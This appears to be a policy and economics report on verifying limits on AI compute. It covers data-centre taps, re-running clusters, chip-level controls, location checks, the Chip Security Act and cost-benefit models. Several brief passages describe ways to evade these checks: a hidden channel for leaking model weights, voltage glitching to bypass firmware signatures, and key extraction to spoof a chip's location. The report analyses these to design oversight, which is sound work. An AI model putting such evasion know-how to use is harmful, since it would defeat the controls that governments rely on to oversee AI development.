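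The building and hardware for these checks would cost much more than the computing time. The same design calls for at least three small clusters inside the data centre: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. They all do the same work, and their results have to match before any result leaves the room. Security would have to be much stricter than in the rest of the building, because the clusters would handle model weights and private conversations, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. Three racks at $4 million each would cost $12 million, or 0.13% of the price of Colossus 1.

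A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for this room. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything about the private data, but producing it takes extra computing. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights. Making 11,000 proofs a day would therefore take about 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the fleet. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs, or 0.5%, for the same guarantee. This assumes that the computing needed grows with the square root of the model's size, a pattern that zkLLM's developers measured only on much smaller models.

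Re-running is less conclusive if the second answer can differ slightly from the first. Rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers, and this order can change with the number of users in a batch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calculates that a verifier who tolerates these differences leaves about 0.1 bits per token for hidden messages. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, this adds up to 40 Mb/s, enough to steal a 1 TB model in under three days.

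Operators can solve this by recording the batch size, software version and other settings so that the calculation can be repeated exactly. Cankaya argues that this needn't slow the models down, and DeepSeek has released software that gives repeatable results with reportedly little loss of speed. If the requirement reduced throughput by even 1%, it would cost more than the checking clusters and the edge taps combined.

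### The 1% and 10% targets

In a note on taps, Cankaya aims to keep the cost below 5% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The later system overview raises the upper limit to 10%. These figures are guesses about what governments and companies would accept, and Cankaya adds that paying far more to avoid a catastrophe would be sensible.

The table adds up the costs for a site like Colossus 1, with 200,000 GPUs and a price of $9.3 billion.

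| Item | Share of upfront cost |
|---|---|
| Edge taps with a full set of backups | 0.02% |
| Drives for one year of records | 0.6% |
| Three racks for re-running work | 0.1% |
| Taps on storage links | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Taps on optical links between chips | 0.2% to 1.5% |
| One day's shutdown to install the inner taps | 0.15% |

Edge taps, records and checking computers come to about 0.7%, within the ideal target of 1%. Adding the inner taps brings the total to between 1.4% and 3.2%, which is above that target but below 5%. Guards, enclosures, installation labour, taps on copper and the drives for samples from between the chips would all cost extra.

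The percentages deserve some caution because Cankaya wrote or co-wrote all three main studies behind them and describes some of the figures as rough working estimates. The note also switches between a data centre's upfront cost and its total cost of ownership, which includes years of electricity and staff. If running the site added 50% to the upfront cost, 1.5% of the lifetime total would be 2.25% of the upfront cost. The worked examples all divide by the purchase price, so the lower figures are probably shares of upfront cost.

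The targets would be much harder to meet at small sites. A site with 10,000 GPUs costs about $465 million at the same price per GPU, and three checking racks would cost 2.6% of that, not including taps. Several sites could share one checking facility, but confidential data would then have to leave each building. Smaller checking computers would cost less, but they would still need to run the models that the site serves.

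## Testimony from experts and chipmakers on building controls into chips

Governments could ask chipmakers to build the controls into the hardware instead of surrounding pods with limiters, cameras and inspectors. No AI chip yet caps its own traffic with chips outside an approved group, so such a cap has no market price. Most of the evidence is testimony from researchers who study the designs, companies that would have to produce them, and campaigners for and against a law on chip tracking.

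### Four controls and what they would save

A chip with RAND's Fixed Set refuses fast connections to any chip outside its group. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a primer from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Fist, Burga and Chilukuri suggest letting the exporter update the limit after the sale. This would help because the limit may need revising every year, while chips stay in use for several. But anyone who stole the key that authorises updates could lift the limit. If the limit held, rewiring a pod would not get around it, so inspectors would have much less reason to check switches and cables.

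An expiring licence (researchers call it offline licensing) lets a chip run for a set time or a set number of operations. In RAND's version, an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. A government can switch off the retrofit at any time, whereas with licences, a country that expelled the inspectors would soon lose the use of its chips. The licences would have to be short, though, because in the 30 days before a monthly licence ran out, 100,000 H100s could complete more than 240 forbidden training runs at the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations.

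A location check works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time $t$, the chip's distance from the server is at most

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 600 km away, which rules out mainland China. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the key and give it to a computer near the server, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem.

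The most ambitious control is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which adds a second processor to monitor the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how this guarantee processor checks the chip's work against agreed rules, which the parties can later change together. A sealed enclosure around the hardware either shows signs of tampering or permanently disables the chip if someone breaks in. The processor could count the operations in a training run without revealing the code or the weights.

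| Control | Costs it could reduce | Work that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth cap in the chip | Separate limiters; checks of cables and switches | Looking for tampered chips |
| Expiring licence | Staff on call to respond to violations | Deciding who gets a renewal |
| Location check | Visits to count chips | Checking how the chips are wired and used |
| flexHEG | Taps, computers for re-running work, code reviewers | Examining enclosures |

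### How long development would take

Scher and Thiergart give the most optimistic estimate, two to five years for new, more secure chips, including the time to replace the chips now in service. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, gives 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use.

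| Estimate | Total time | If work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 2 to 5 years | 2029 to 2032 |
| Petrie and Aarne | 3.7 to 7.9 years | late 2030 to late 2034 |
| Ansari | 5.5 to 8 years | mid-2032 to early 2035 |

Even the longer estimates may be too short for a strict agreement. Petrie and Aarne assume that companies keep buying chips at the recent rate, so old chips quickly become a small share of the total. A treaty that restricted new models could slow those purchases. Old chips would also matter for longer under a low training limit. H100s may be of little use for frontier training in 2030, but 16 of them could still perform $10^{24}$ operations in two years. Inspectors would have to monitor such chips until they broke or someone retrofitted them.

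A retrofitted flexHEG could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging the guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server, or replacing the network card with a guarantee processor that also does the card's job. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, however, the fast links between trays bypass the network cards, so a processor there would miss most of the traffic inside the rack.

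Firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, is quicker to change than hardware. The manufacturer has to sign each new version, but an attacker with physical access may be able to get around the signature check. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which the attacker briefly disturbs the power supply just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, causing a vulnerable chip to accept unauthorised code.

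Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. That now looks unlikely, since in April 2026 Ansari still classed it among mechanisms without working prototypes. Ansari puts bandwidth caps inside the chip in a lower category, "speculative", but expects external limits on cluster size to need only ordinary engineering. The experts therefore expect the retrofit to be ready sooner than controls built into chips.

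### Chip area and lost performance

Petrie has designed a small security block that can count operations and check licences, using fewer than 40,000 transistors. According to Ansari, a chip might contain 10,000 of them, so that an attacker could not disable the control by breaking just one. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would add at most

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%.$$

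If the price rose in proportion, each H100 would cost about $156 more, or $16 million for 100,000 chips. Silicon is only part of the price of an AI chip, so the added manufacturing cost should be lower. But the calculation leaves out engineers' time, testing and any delay to a new product.

Ansari points out that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through a guarantee processor. This is a serious gap, because even a 1% loss of throughput would cost more than the external limiters. Petrie and Aarne list minimal effects on speed, power use and reliability as design goals, not as measured results.

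The closest figure is the 2% loss that Nvidia gives as the best case for confidential computing. Some proposed controls would build on this feature, which also lets a chip prove which firmware it is running. For a pod of 128 GPUs costing $6 million, making up the loss would take about $122,000 of extra hardware, about 20 times the price of the parts for an external limiter.

The figure is also of little use for judging heavy work spread over many chips. Ansari, drawing on an earlier flexHEG report, says confidential computing on GPUs does not yet cover such workloads, although Nvidia has said a later generation will. Confidential computing is also weak against physical attacks, as CNAS also notes. This weakness matters more under an arms control agreement, because the prover has access to the chips every day.

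### Where built-in controls would be cheaper than inspectors

Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. They do not estimate what a flexHEG would cost.

Even if built-in controls added only 1% to the price of chips, they would cost more than inspectors at a large site. For 100,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, that 1% is $31 million, while keeping two resident inspectors on duty at all hours would cost about $22 million over four years. At 1%, controls that replaced the residents entirely would save money only at sites with fewer than about 71,000 H100s. If they replaced 11 days of visits a year instead, the limit would be about 2,400 H100s.

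For a cluster of 16 chips, by contrast, the controls would cost $5,000, while four years of visits would cost about $760,000. Built-in controls are therefore most valuable for the thousands of small clusters that no inspectorate could afford to visit.

The draft treaty would instead move those clusters into larger buildings, which would cost perhaps $17 billion. Adding 1% to the price of their 1.7 million H100-equivalents would cost about $530 million. Owners could then leave the clusters where they were, but would first have to replace or retrofit the hardware.

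Someone would still have to examine a sample of the enclosures. To be 95% confident that cheats had opened fewer than 1,000 out of 1.7 million, inspectors would need to check about 5,100 chips at random and find no tampering. These chips would be spread across thousands of universities and offices, so posting them to a laboratory would be cheaper than sending inspectors, provided the owner couldn't substitute an untampered chip for the one selected.

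### The price of a location check

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, estimates that a software-based system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Campaigners quote this estimate most often. CNAS and Ansari repeat it, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites similar research by the same group, so these four sources amount to one estimate. For the same money, a government could send inspectors to about five sites for 11 days each in one year.

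The low price is plausible because much of the technology already exists. Transformer reports that Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the necessary data. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, since the chips already have the hardware to communicate with the servers.

A full enforcement system would cost more than the software. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, a central body to record where each chip should be, and inspectors to investigate suspicious results. It concludes that location checks would be more cost-effective than inspections as the number of chips grows, but warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little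 attention.

Some chip engineers prefer a different kind of check. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one describes machines that regularly confirm they are still near one another, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. A similar check might show a verifier that a pod still contains the chips its owner declared.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using timing checks first, then video or a visit if something looks wrong. Eleven days of inspection at each of the 5,000 sites assumed to have more than 100 H100-equivalents would cost €825 million a year. If the checks raised doubts about one site in 20, visiting only those would cost about €41 million. The saving applies only to visits that confirm where the chips are, because a pod can be at the right address and still be cabled wrongly.

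CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, suggests periodic audits for sites without an internet connection, which can't respond to the messages. These sites would include facilities built to the SL5 draft, so some of the best-protected data centres would still need visits.

### Chipmakers' objections

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's public position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia's concern about security has some basis, because if a regulator can disable chips remotely, a hacker who steals the regulator's keys may be able to disable them too, perhaps thousands at once. Even CNAS, which favours built-in controls, warns against repeating the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device whose deliberate back door created severe security and privacy flaws.

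CAIS Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported chips, explicitly does not require kill switches. That answers much of the objection to location checks, which only report where a chip is. It is a weaker defence of expiring licences or bandwidth caps, which work by restricting what the chip can do. CNAS suggests requiring several governments and companies to agree before anyone issues a licence, which would make misuse harder but also slow renewals in an emergency.

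In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also described the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled the company's technical staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is a supporter's memory of a private conversation, but it fits what Nvidia says about its existing telemetry.

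Lost sales could be the largest cost, because foreign customers who suspected American chips of spying might buy Chinese ones. Losing one order for 100,000 H100s would reduce a chipmaker's revenue by about $3.1 billion, roughly 3,000 times the IAPS estimate for location checks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether the bill's controls would preserve global trust in American technology, and Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) argues that tracking could do more harm than good. Nobody seems to have surveyed buyers to find out how many would switch.

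CNAS argues that building controls into chips could increase sales. The United States restricts exports to whole countries partly because it can't tell where chips go after they are exported, and this gives foreign firms a reason to avoid American suppliers. CNAS proposes easing the rules for chips with reliable location checks. The effect on chipmakers therefore depends largely on whether the controls replace other restrictions or are added to them. In late 2026, Congress is planning to combine the controls with a tighter ban on sales to China.

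### How independent the witnesses are

The researchers who support built-in controls are a small group. Aarne co-wrote the IAPS cost estimate, the 2025 flexHEG study and the 2024 report from which Ansari takes the development times. Fist also worked on the 2024 report and on the CNAS primer. When their papers agree, it is often because one quotes another.

A workshop in August 2024 brought together researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, including specialists from outside this circle. O'Gara and colleagues, who wrote up the results, wrote that protection against tampering is essential but still unsolved for attackers as capable as a state. They listed cost, effects on operations and lead time as open questions and gave no price. Kulp and Petrie, who had already proposed mechanisms, were among the ten co-authors.

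Chipmakers know far more about their products than any of these researchers, but they would bear the cost of a mandate and have good reason to exaggerate it. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Nvidia's admission that its chips can already gather location data. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne want governments to adopt flexHEG, yet they say the version built into the chip could take up to eight years. A chipmaker could settle many of these questions by publishing the chip area, power use and throughput of a test chip with and without the controls.

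### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version at length. The Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism, within a year of the law taking effect, for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could choose among several kinds, including timing checks and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly points out that periodic audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler might have time to put the chips back before an audit.

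Negotiators have since added the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), they released the text on 8 December with two related measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The package targets sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, smuggling, and exports of chipmaking equipment. On 9 December it was due to go to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for final votes, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days. There appears to be no official estimate of what the Chip Security Act would cost chipmakers or the government.

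The Act would do little to enforce a bandwidth limit. It covers chips abroad, so it would not help another country check an American data centre. CAIS Action Fund also quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. Bandwidth caps and expiring licences both do this, so if the final law keeps the clause, the Commerce Department would need separate authority to require them.

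## Economic models: weighing the costs against the stakes

Controls built into chips are still years away, so a government that wanted bandwidth limits soon would have to pay for the retrofit. Whether it should do so depends on the total cost, how much useful AI the limits would hold back, and how much they would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

### The bill for one large site

Colossus 1, a $9.3 billion data centre with 200,000 GPUs, is a convenient example because Cankaya compared the price of taps with its cost. The table combines Cankaya's tap prices with the earlier estimates for limiters, security and inspectors.

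| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Limiters for 1,563 pods | $9 million | $25 million |
| Enclosures, power filters, noise generators and sensors | $12 million | $52 million |
| Resident inspectors for four years | $4 million | $22 million |
| Edge taps | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Drives for one year of records | $52 million | $52 million |
| Three racks for re-running work | $12 million | $12 million |
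| Taps on storage links | $28 million | $74 million |
| Taps on optical links between chips | $19 million | $140 million |
| One day's shutdown for installation | $14 million | $14 million |
| Total | $151 million | $393 million |

The low figure for inspectors covers two people working ordinary hours, and the high figure covers keeping two on duty around the clock. Guards, installation labour and taps on copper links would cost extra.

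A bandwidth limit needs only the limiters, the enclosures and the inspectors. Together they cost $25 million to $99 million, or 0.3% to 1.1% of the price of the site. The full set of equipment costs 1.6% to 4.2%.

Lost throughput could easily cost more than all of this. Replacing 1% of the site's output takes about $93 million of new capacity, roughly the same as the highest cost estimate for the bandwidth limit. A 4% loss would cost about as much as everything in the table, and a 10% loss would cost just over $1 billion.

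Nobody has measured the loss for rack-sized pods. For 8-GPU servers, SemiAnalysis's tests suggest losses of 13% to 55% at the speeds most services probably sell, which would cost this site $1.4 billion to $11 billion. If the site served only DeepSeek-R1 under the 2024 limit of 1 Mb/s, making up the lost output would cost nearly $98 billion, more than ten times the site's price.

The choice of cap and pod size therefore matters far more than the price of any device, so a verifier should be willing to buy better sensors if they allow a looser cap. Spending another $52 million on enclosures would pay for itself if it recovered 0.6% of throughput.

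### What a delay costs

The best public estimate of the cost of delay comes from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a new 100-megawatt data centre over 12 years, including construction, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue, and estimates that it would be worth roughly $10 billion to its owner.

| Change at a US site | Loss of value |
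|---|---|
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A three-month delay would cost about $2 million a day. Based on another site that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe, 100 megawatts would power about 50,000 chips. Those chips would need 391 limiters, with parts costing $2.3 million in total. If installing the limiters delayed the opening by two days, the delay would cost more than the parts.

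Closing a running site for a day costs more than opening it a day late. The same model puts revenue at full capacity at nearly $200 million a month, or about $6.5 million a day. Most of the revenue from a day's closure is lost permanently, whereas a late opening postpones most of the revenue. Even so, if waiting for the limiters would delay opening by more than three or four days, the owner would do better to open without them and close for a day later to install them. The verifier might not accept this, since the site would run without a limit in the meantime.

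The time needed to prepare the equipment, which Scher and Thiergart estimate at under two years, could matter more than the equipment's price. A rule that kept new data centres closed for 18 months would cost each one almost 9% of its value.

Governments already impose costs about as large as monitoring would. Carnegie's example site would cost about $3.8 billion upfront, at $4 million per rack and $10 million per megawatt for the building. The full set of monitoring equipment would cost 4.2% of that, or $160 million, slightly less than the loss from moderate tariffs.

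Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. They trust the trends more than any single figure. The model measures the loss to one owner, but if an agreement delayed every site at once, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, so customers would bear more of the loss and owners less.

### Lost efficiency as lost time

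AI is becoming cheaper so quickly that even a large increase in cost would set prices back by only a few weeks or months. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an increase in cost by a factor $k$ sets prices back by

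$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 13}\ \text{years}.$$

A 10% increase equals about two weeks of progress, and a doubling equals about 14 weeks. But Roodman and Bye found that the rate slows over time, with the cost of a newly reached score falling 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

| Increase in cost | At 75-fold a year | At 13-fold a year | At 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
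| 10% | 8 days | 14 days | 22 days |
| Doubling | 8 weeks | 14 weeks | 23 weeks |
| 11.5-fold (R1 under the 2024 limit) | 30 weeks | 50 weeks | 82 weeks |

Describing a 10% loss of throughput as two weeks of progress makes the limits look cheaper than they are, especially when chips are scarce. An operator who loses 10% of throughput may be unable to buy 11% more chips at any reasonable price. Users then go without that output, which they would have used no matter how cheap each answer had become. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the world to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. If every new site lost 10% of its throughput, making up the difference would cost about $110 billion a year.

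The 13-fold rate is also problematic for an agreement that stops the training of new models, because new models are a large part of why prices fall. In Roodman and Bye's main example, OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for $0.0004 a question. Under a freeze, operators would have to rely on better chips and more efficient ways of running old models to lower prices.

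Roodman and Bye report that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing in general. If cheaper computing were the only source of savings, it would take about 12 weeks to offset a 10% cost increase and more than a year and a half to offset a doubling. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since software for existing models would also improve.

Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmark prices are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Part of the early fall in prices may therefore come from shrinking profits rather than greater efficiency, and only greater efficiency would offset lost throughput.

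### The break-even test

A protective measure is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

$$C < \Delta p \times L,$$

where $C$ is the cost of the measure, $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, and $L$ is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

If 75 sites like Colossus 1 held the world's 15 million monitored GPUs, the equipment and inspectors would cost $11 billion to $29 billion. A 10% loss of throughput would add about $78 billion, so the total cost $C$ ranges from roughly $11 billion to $107 billion.

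The loss depends on which catastrophe the limits prevent. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, counting only deaths in the United States, the 1.3 million deaths from Covid-19 amount to a loss of $13 trillion, and the death of the whole population, about 340 million people, would be a loss of $3,400 trillion.

The reduction in probability is the chance of catastrophe without the measure, multiplied by the share of that risk the measure removes.

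| Chance of catastrophe | Share removed | Reduction in probability | Benefit if $L$ is $13 trillion | Benefit if $L$ is $3,400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $13 million | $3.4 billion |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 billion | $340 billion |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 | $130 billion | $34 trillion |

The limits fail the test at the lowest values, even if the catastrophe would kill every American, and pass at the highest, even for a disaster the size of the Covid-19 pandemic. At the values in between, the result depends on the size of the catastrophe, because a 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk is worth the cost to prevent extinction but not to prevent another Covid-19.

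For extinction, even the $107 billion version needs to reduce the probability by only about 1 in 32,000, but nobody can measure whether a bandwidth limit would achieve even a reduction that small. Disagreements about $\Delta p$ matter much more to the test than disagreements about the price of the taps, because doubling that price would hardly change the answer, while the plausible values of $\Delta p$ differ by a factor of 10,000.

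Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving weight to people who haven't been born. They don't think democratic governments can base their policy on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, because it can justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

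### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones builds a formal model to answer that question. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

In the model, people divide their income $y$ between consumption $c$ and spending $x$ on reducing the risk. They choose $x$ to maximise

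$$u(c) + \bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\,\beta V, \qquad c + x = y.$$

Here $u$ is the satisfaction they get from consumption, $V$ is the value of the rest of their lives, $\beta$ discounts the future, and $\delta(x)$ is the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the period. More spending lowers that chance, with diminishing returns:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha x}.$$

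Without any spending the risk is $\delta_0$. Money can remove at most a share $\varphi$ of it, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly.

In the baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

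| Case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

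However, the baseline result fails the simple break-even test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, at $85,000 of GDP per person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life.

The mismatch seems to come from the units. The March 2025 version of the model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it appears to count ten years of spending as only one. If so, the published answers apply to risks ten times as large. Spending 8.3% of GDP would be right for a 5% risk, and 15.8% for a 10% risk. At the baseline risk of 1%, it would be best to spend nothing, and spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Optimal spending would probably be zero in most of the random runs as well.

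That would weaken Jones's conclusion, but some people would still reach it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those figures for the next decade would still want to spend a great deal. The $107 billion bill for bandwidth limits is also small on this scale, at less than 0.4% of one year's American GDP.

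The model can't show whether bandwidth limits are a good way to spend the money, because its figure for how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove is an assumption. Jones varies that figure from 0% to 99% in the random runs.

Other economic models address whether to build the technology at all, and their conclusions conflict. In a 2024 paper, Jones considered AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. If the AI also made people live longer, fairly large risks could be worth taking. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary of that paper for non-economists, adds the option of pausing the deployment of advanced AI to work on safety. It also allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

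Jones also reviews two related results. Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that faster growth could be safer because it would shorten the dangerous period before society is rich enough to protect itself. Acemoglu and Lensman find that delay can be best when a new technology might do irreversible damage. A bandwidth limit fits their argument fairly well, since governments can lift the limit later but can't undo a catastrophe.

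### The case against paying

The most serious objection is that delay would also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI models that nobody has yet trained could prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year halt would result in 600,000 preventable deaths, or 0.0075% of the world's population. The halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 13,000 to save as many lives as were lost. If new models could prevent half of all deaths, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 270.

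A bandwidth limit leaves existing models running, so this calculation should count only the benefits that require larger new models. Researchers could still use existing models to look for medicines, but if the next models would be much better at medical research, the lost benefit could be very large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of these benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

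The second of these reasons means that a limit could increase the risk instead of reducing it. If it restrained only the more careful developers, the less careful ones might take the lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a race led by authoritarian governments would be more likely to cause a catastrophic accident, since such governments tend to suppress dissent and hide failures. This is a strong argument against a limit on one side only, but a weaker one against an agreement that binds both sides, if the checks work.

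Some people doubt that the danger is large. No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there is no record to check estimates against. Surveys of researchers collect opinions, and the answers change with the wording of the question. A government might put the risk at 0.01% and expect limits to remove 1% of that risk. Even if it counted the death of every American, it would value the limits at $3.4 billion, so it would be right not to pay $11 billion for them.

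Limits that don't work could also do harm by creating false confidence. A country that trusted the checks might slow its own research or put less money into defences while its rival cheated. Suppose the limits work with probability $q$. If they work, they reduce the risk by $r$, and if they fail, the false confidence raises it by $h$. The expected reduction is

$$\Delta p = qr - (1-q)h,$$

which is positive only when

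$$q > \frac{h}{r+h}.$$

If false confidence does half as much harm as working limits do good, the limits have to work more than a third of the time to do more good than harm. The software-only limiter would fall short of that against a hostile government, since an average programmer could defeat it. This is a reason to pay for proper testing, or to rely less on the limits until somebody has tried hard to break them.

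### The cost of the halt itself

A halt would cost far more than the limiters, taps and inspectors used to check it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Nobody knows how much a delay that long would reduce economic growth.

Suppose it lowered American growth by half a percentage point a year from 2027 to the end of 2039. Output would be 0.5% lower in the first year and 6.5% lower in the last. With GDP otherwise fixed at about $29 trillion, the losses would add up to roughly $13 trillion, more than 100 times the $107 billion cost of verification.

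The break-even point changes just as much. If the loss to be prevented is that of every American life, verification has to reduce the risk by about 1 in 32,000 to justify its cost, while this halt would have to reduce it by about 1 in 260. A critic can therefore reasonably think that verification is cheap and still oppose the agreement.

Which cost to use depends on the decision. If governments have already agreed to stop training large models, verification should be judged by how much safer it makes them than an unverified promise would. The cost of the halt can be left out, because they would bear it anyway. But if neither side would agree without verification, the costs and benefits of the halt and of verification have to be counted together. Counting the whole benefit of the halt but only the cost of the equipment would overstate the limiters' value.

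Verification could also be useful without a halt. A government might install the limiters in advance and leave them in the fast position, so that it could slow training within days if the danger became clearer. It would pay for the equipment and some inspections, but data centres would lose hardly any throughput until it switched the limiters to a slower setting.

### When training is mostly inference

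The benefit of a bandwidth limit is also uncertain because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, which a cap may hardly slow. Suppose that generating attempts at tasks takes up a share $g$ of a training run and the cap doesn't affect it, but everything else takes 100 times as long. The whole run then takes

$$g + 100\,(1-g)$$

times as long as before. With no generation, the factor is 100. It falls to about 50 when generation takes up half of the run, 11 at 90% and 2 at 99%. A three-month run would last 25 years in the first case and only six months in the last.

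The real slowdown could be greater, though it isn't clear by how much, because the chips that generate the attempts regularly need updated weights, which also have to cross the limited link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also want researchers to find out how much more capable such training can make a model.

In the break-even test, a weaker slowdown means that the limits remove a smaller share of the risk for the same cost. Limits that pass the test comfortably for one way of training might therefore fail it for another. Scher and Thiergart recognised in 2024 that agreements might eventually have to cover inference and the later stages of training. The verifier would then have to check what the chips compute as well as how much data they exchange, which would require more of the expensive items in the table, such as records, taps and computers for re-running work.

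### Anthropic's six-week delay

One leading company, Anthropic, has accepted a delay that no law required. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

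Anthropic hasn't put a dollar figure on the delay. If 200,000 chips had stood idle for six weeks, the lost computing would have been worth about $600 million at $3 per chip-hour. But the company's research continued, so it could use the chips for other work. Most of the cost probably came from the risk of falling behind competitors.

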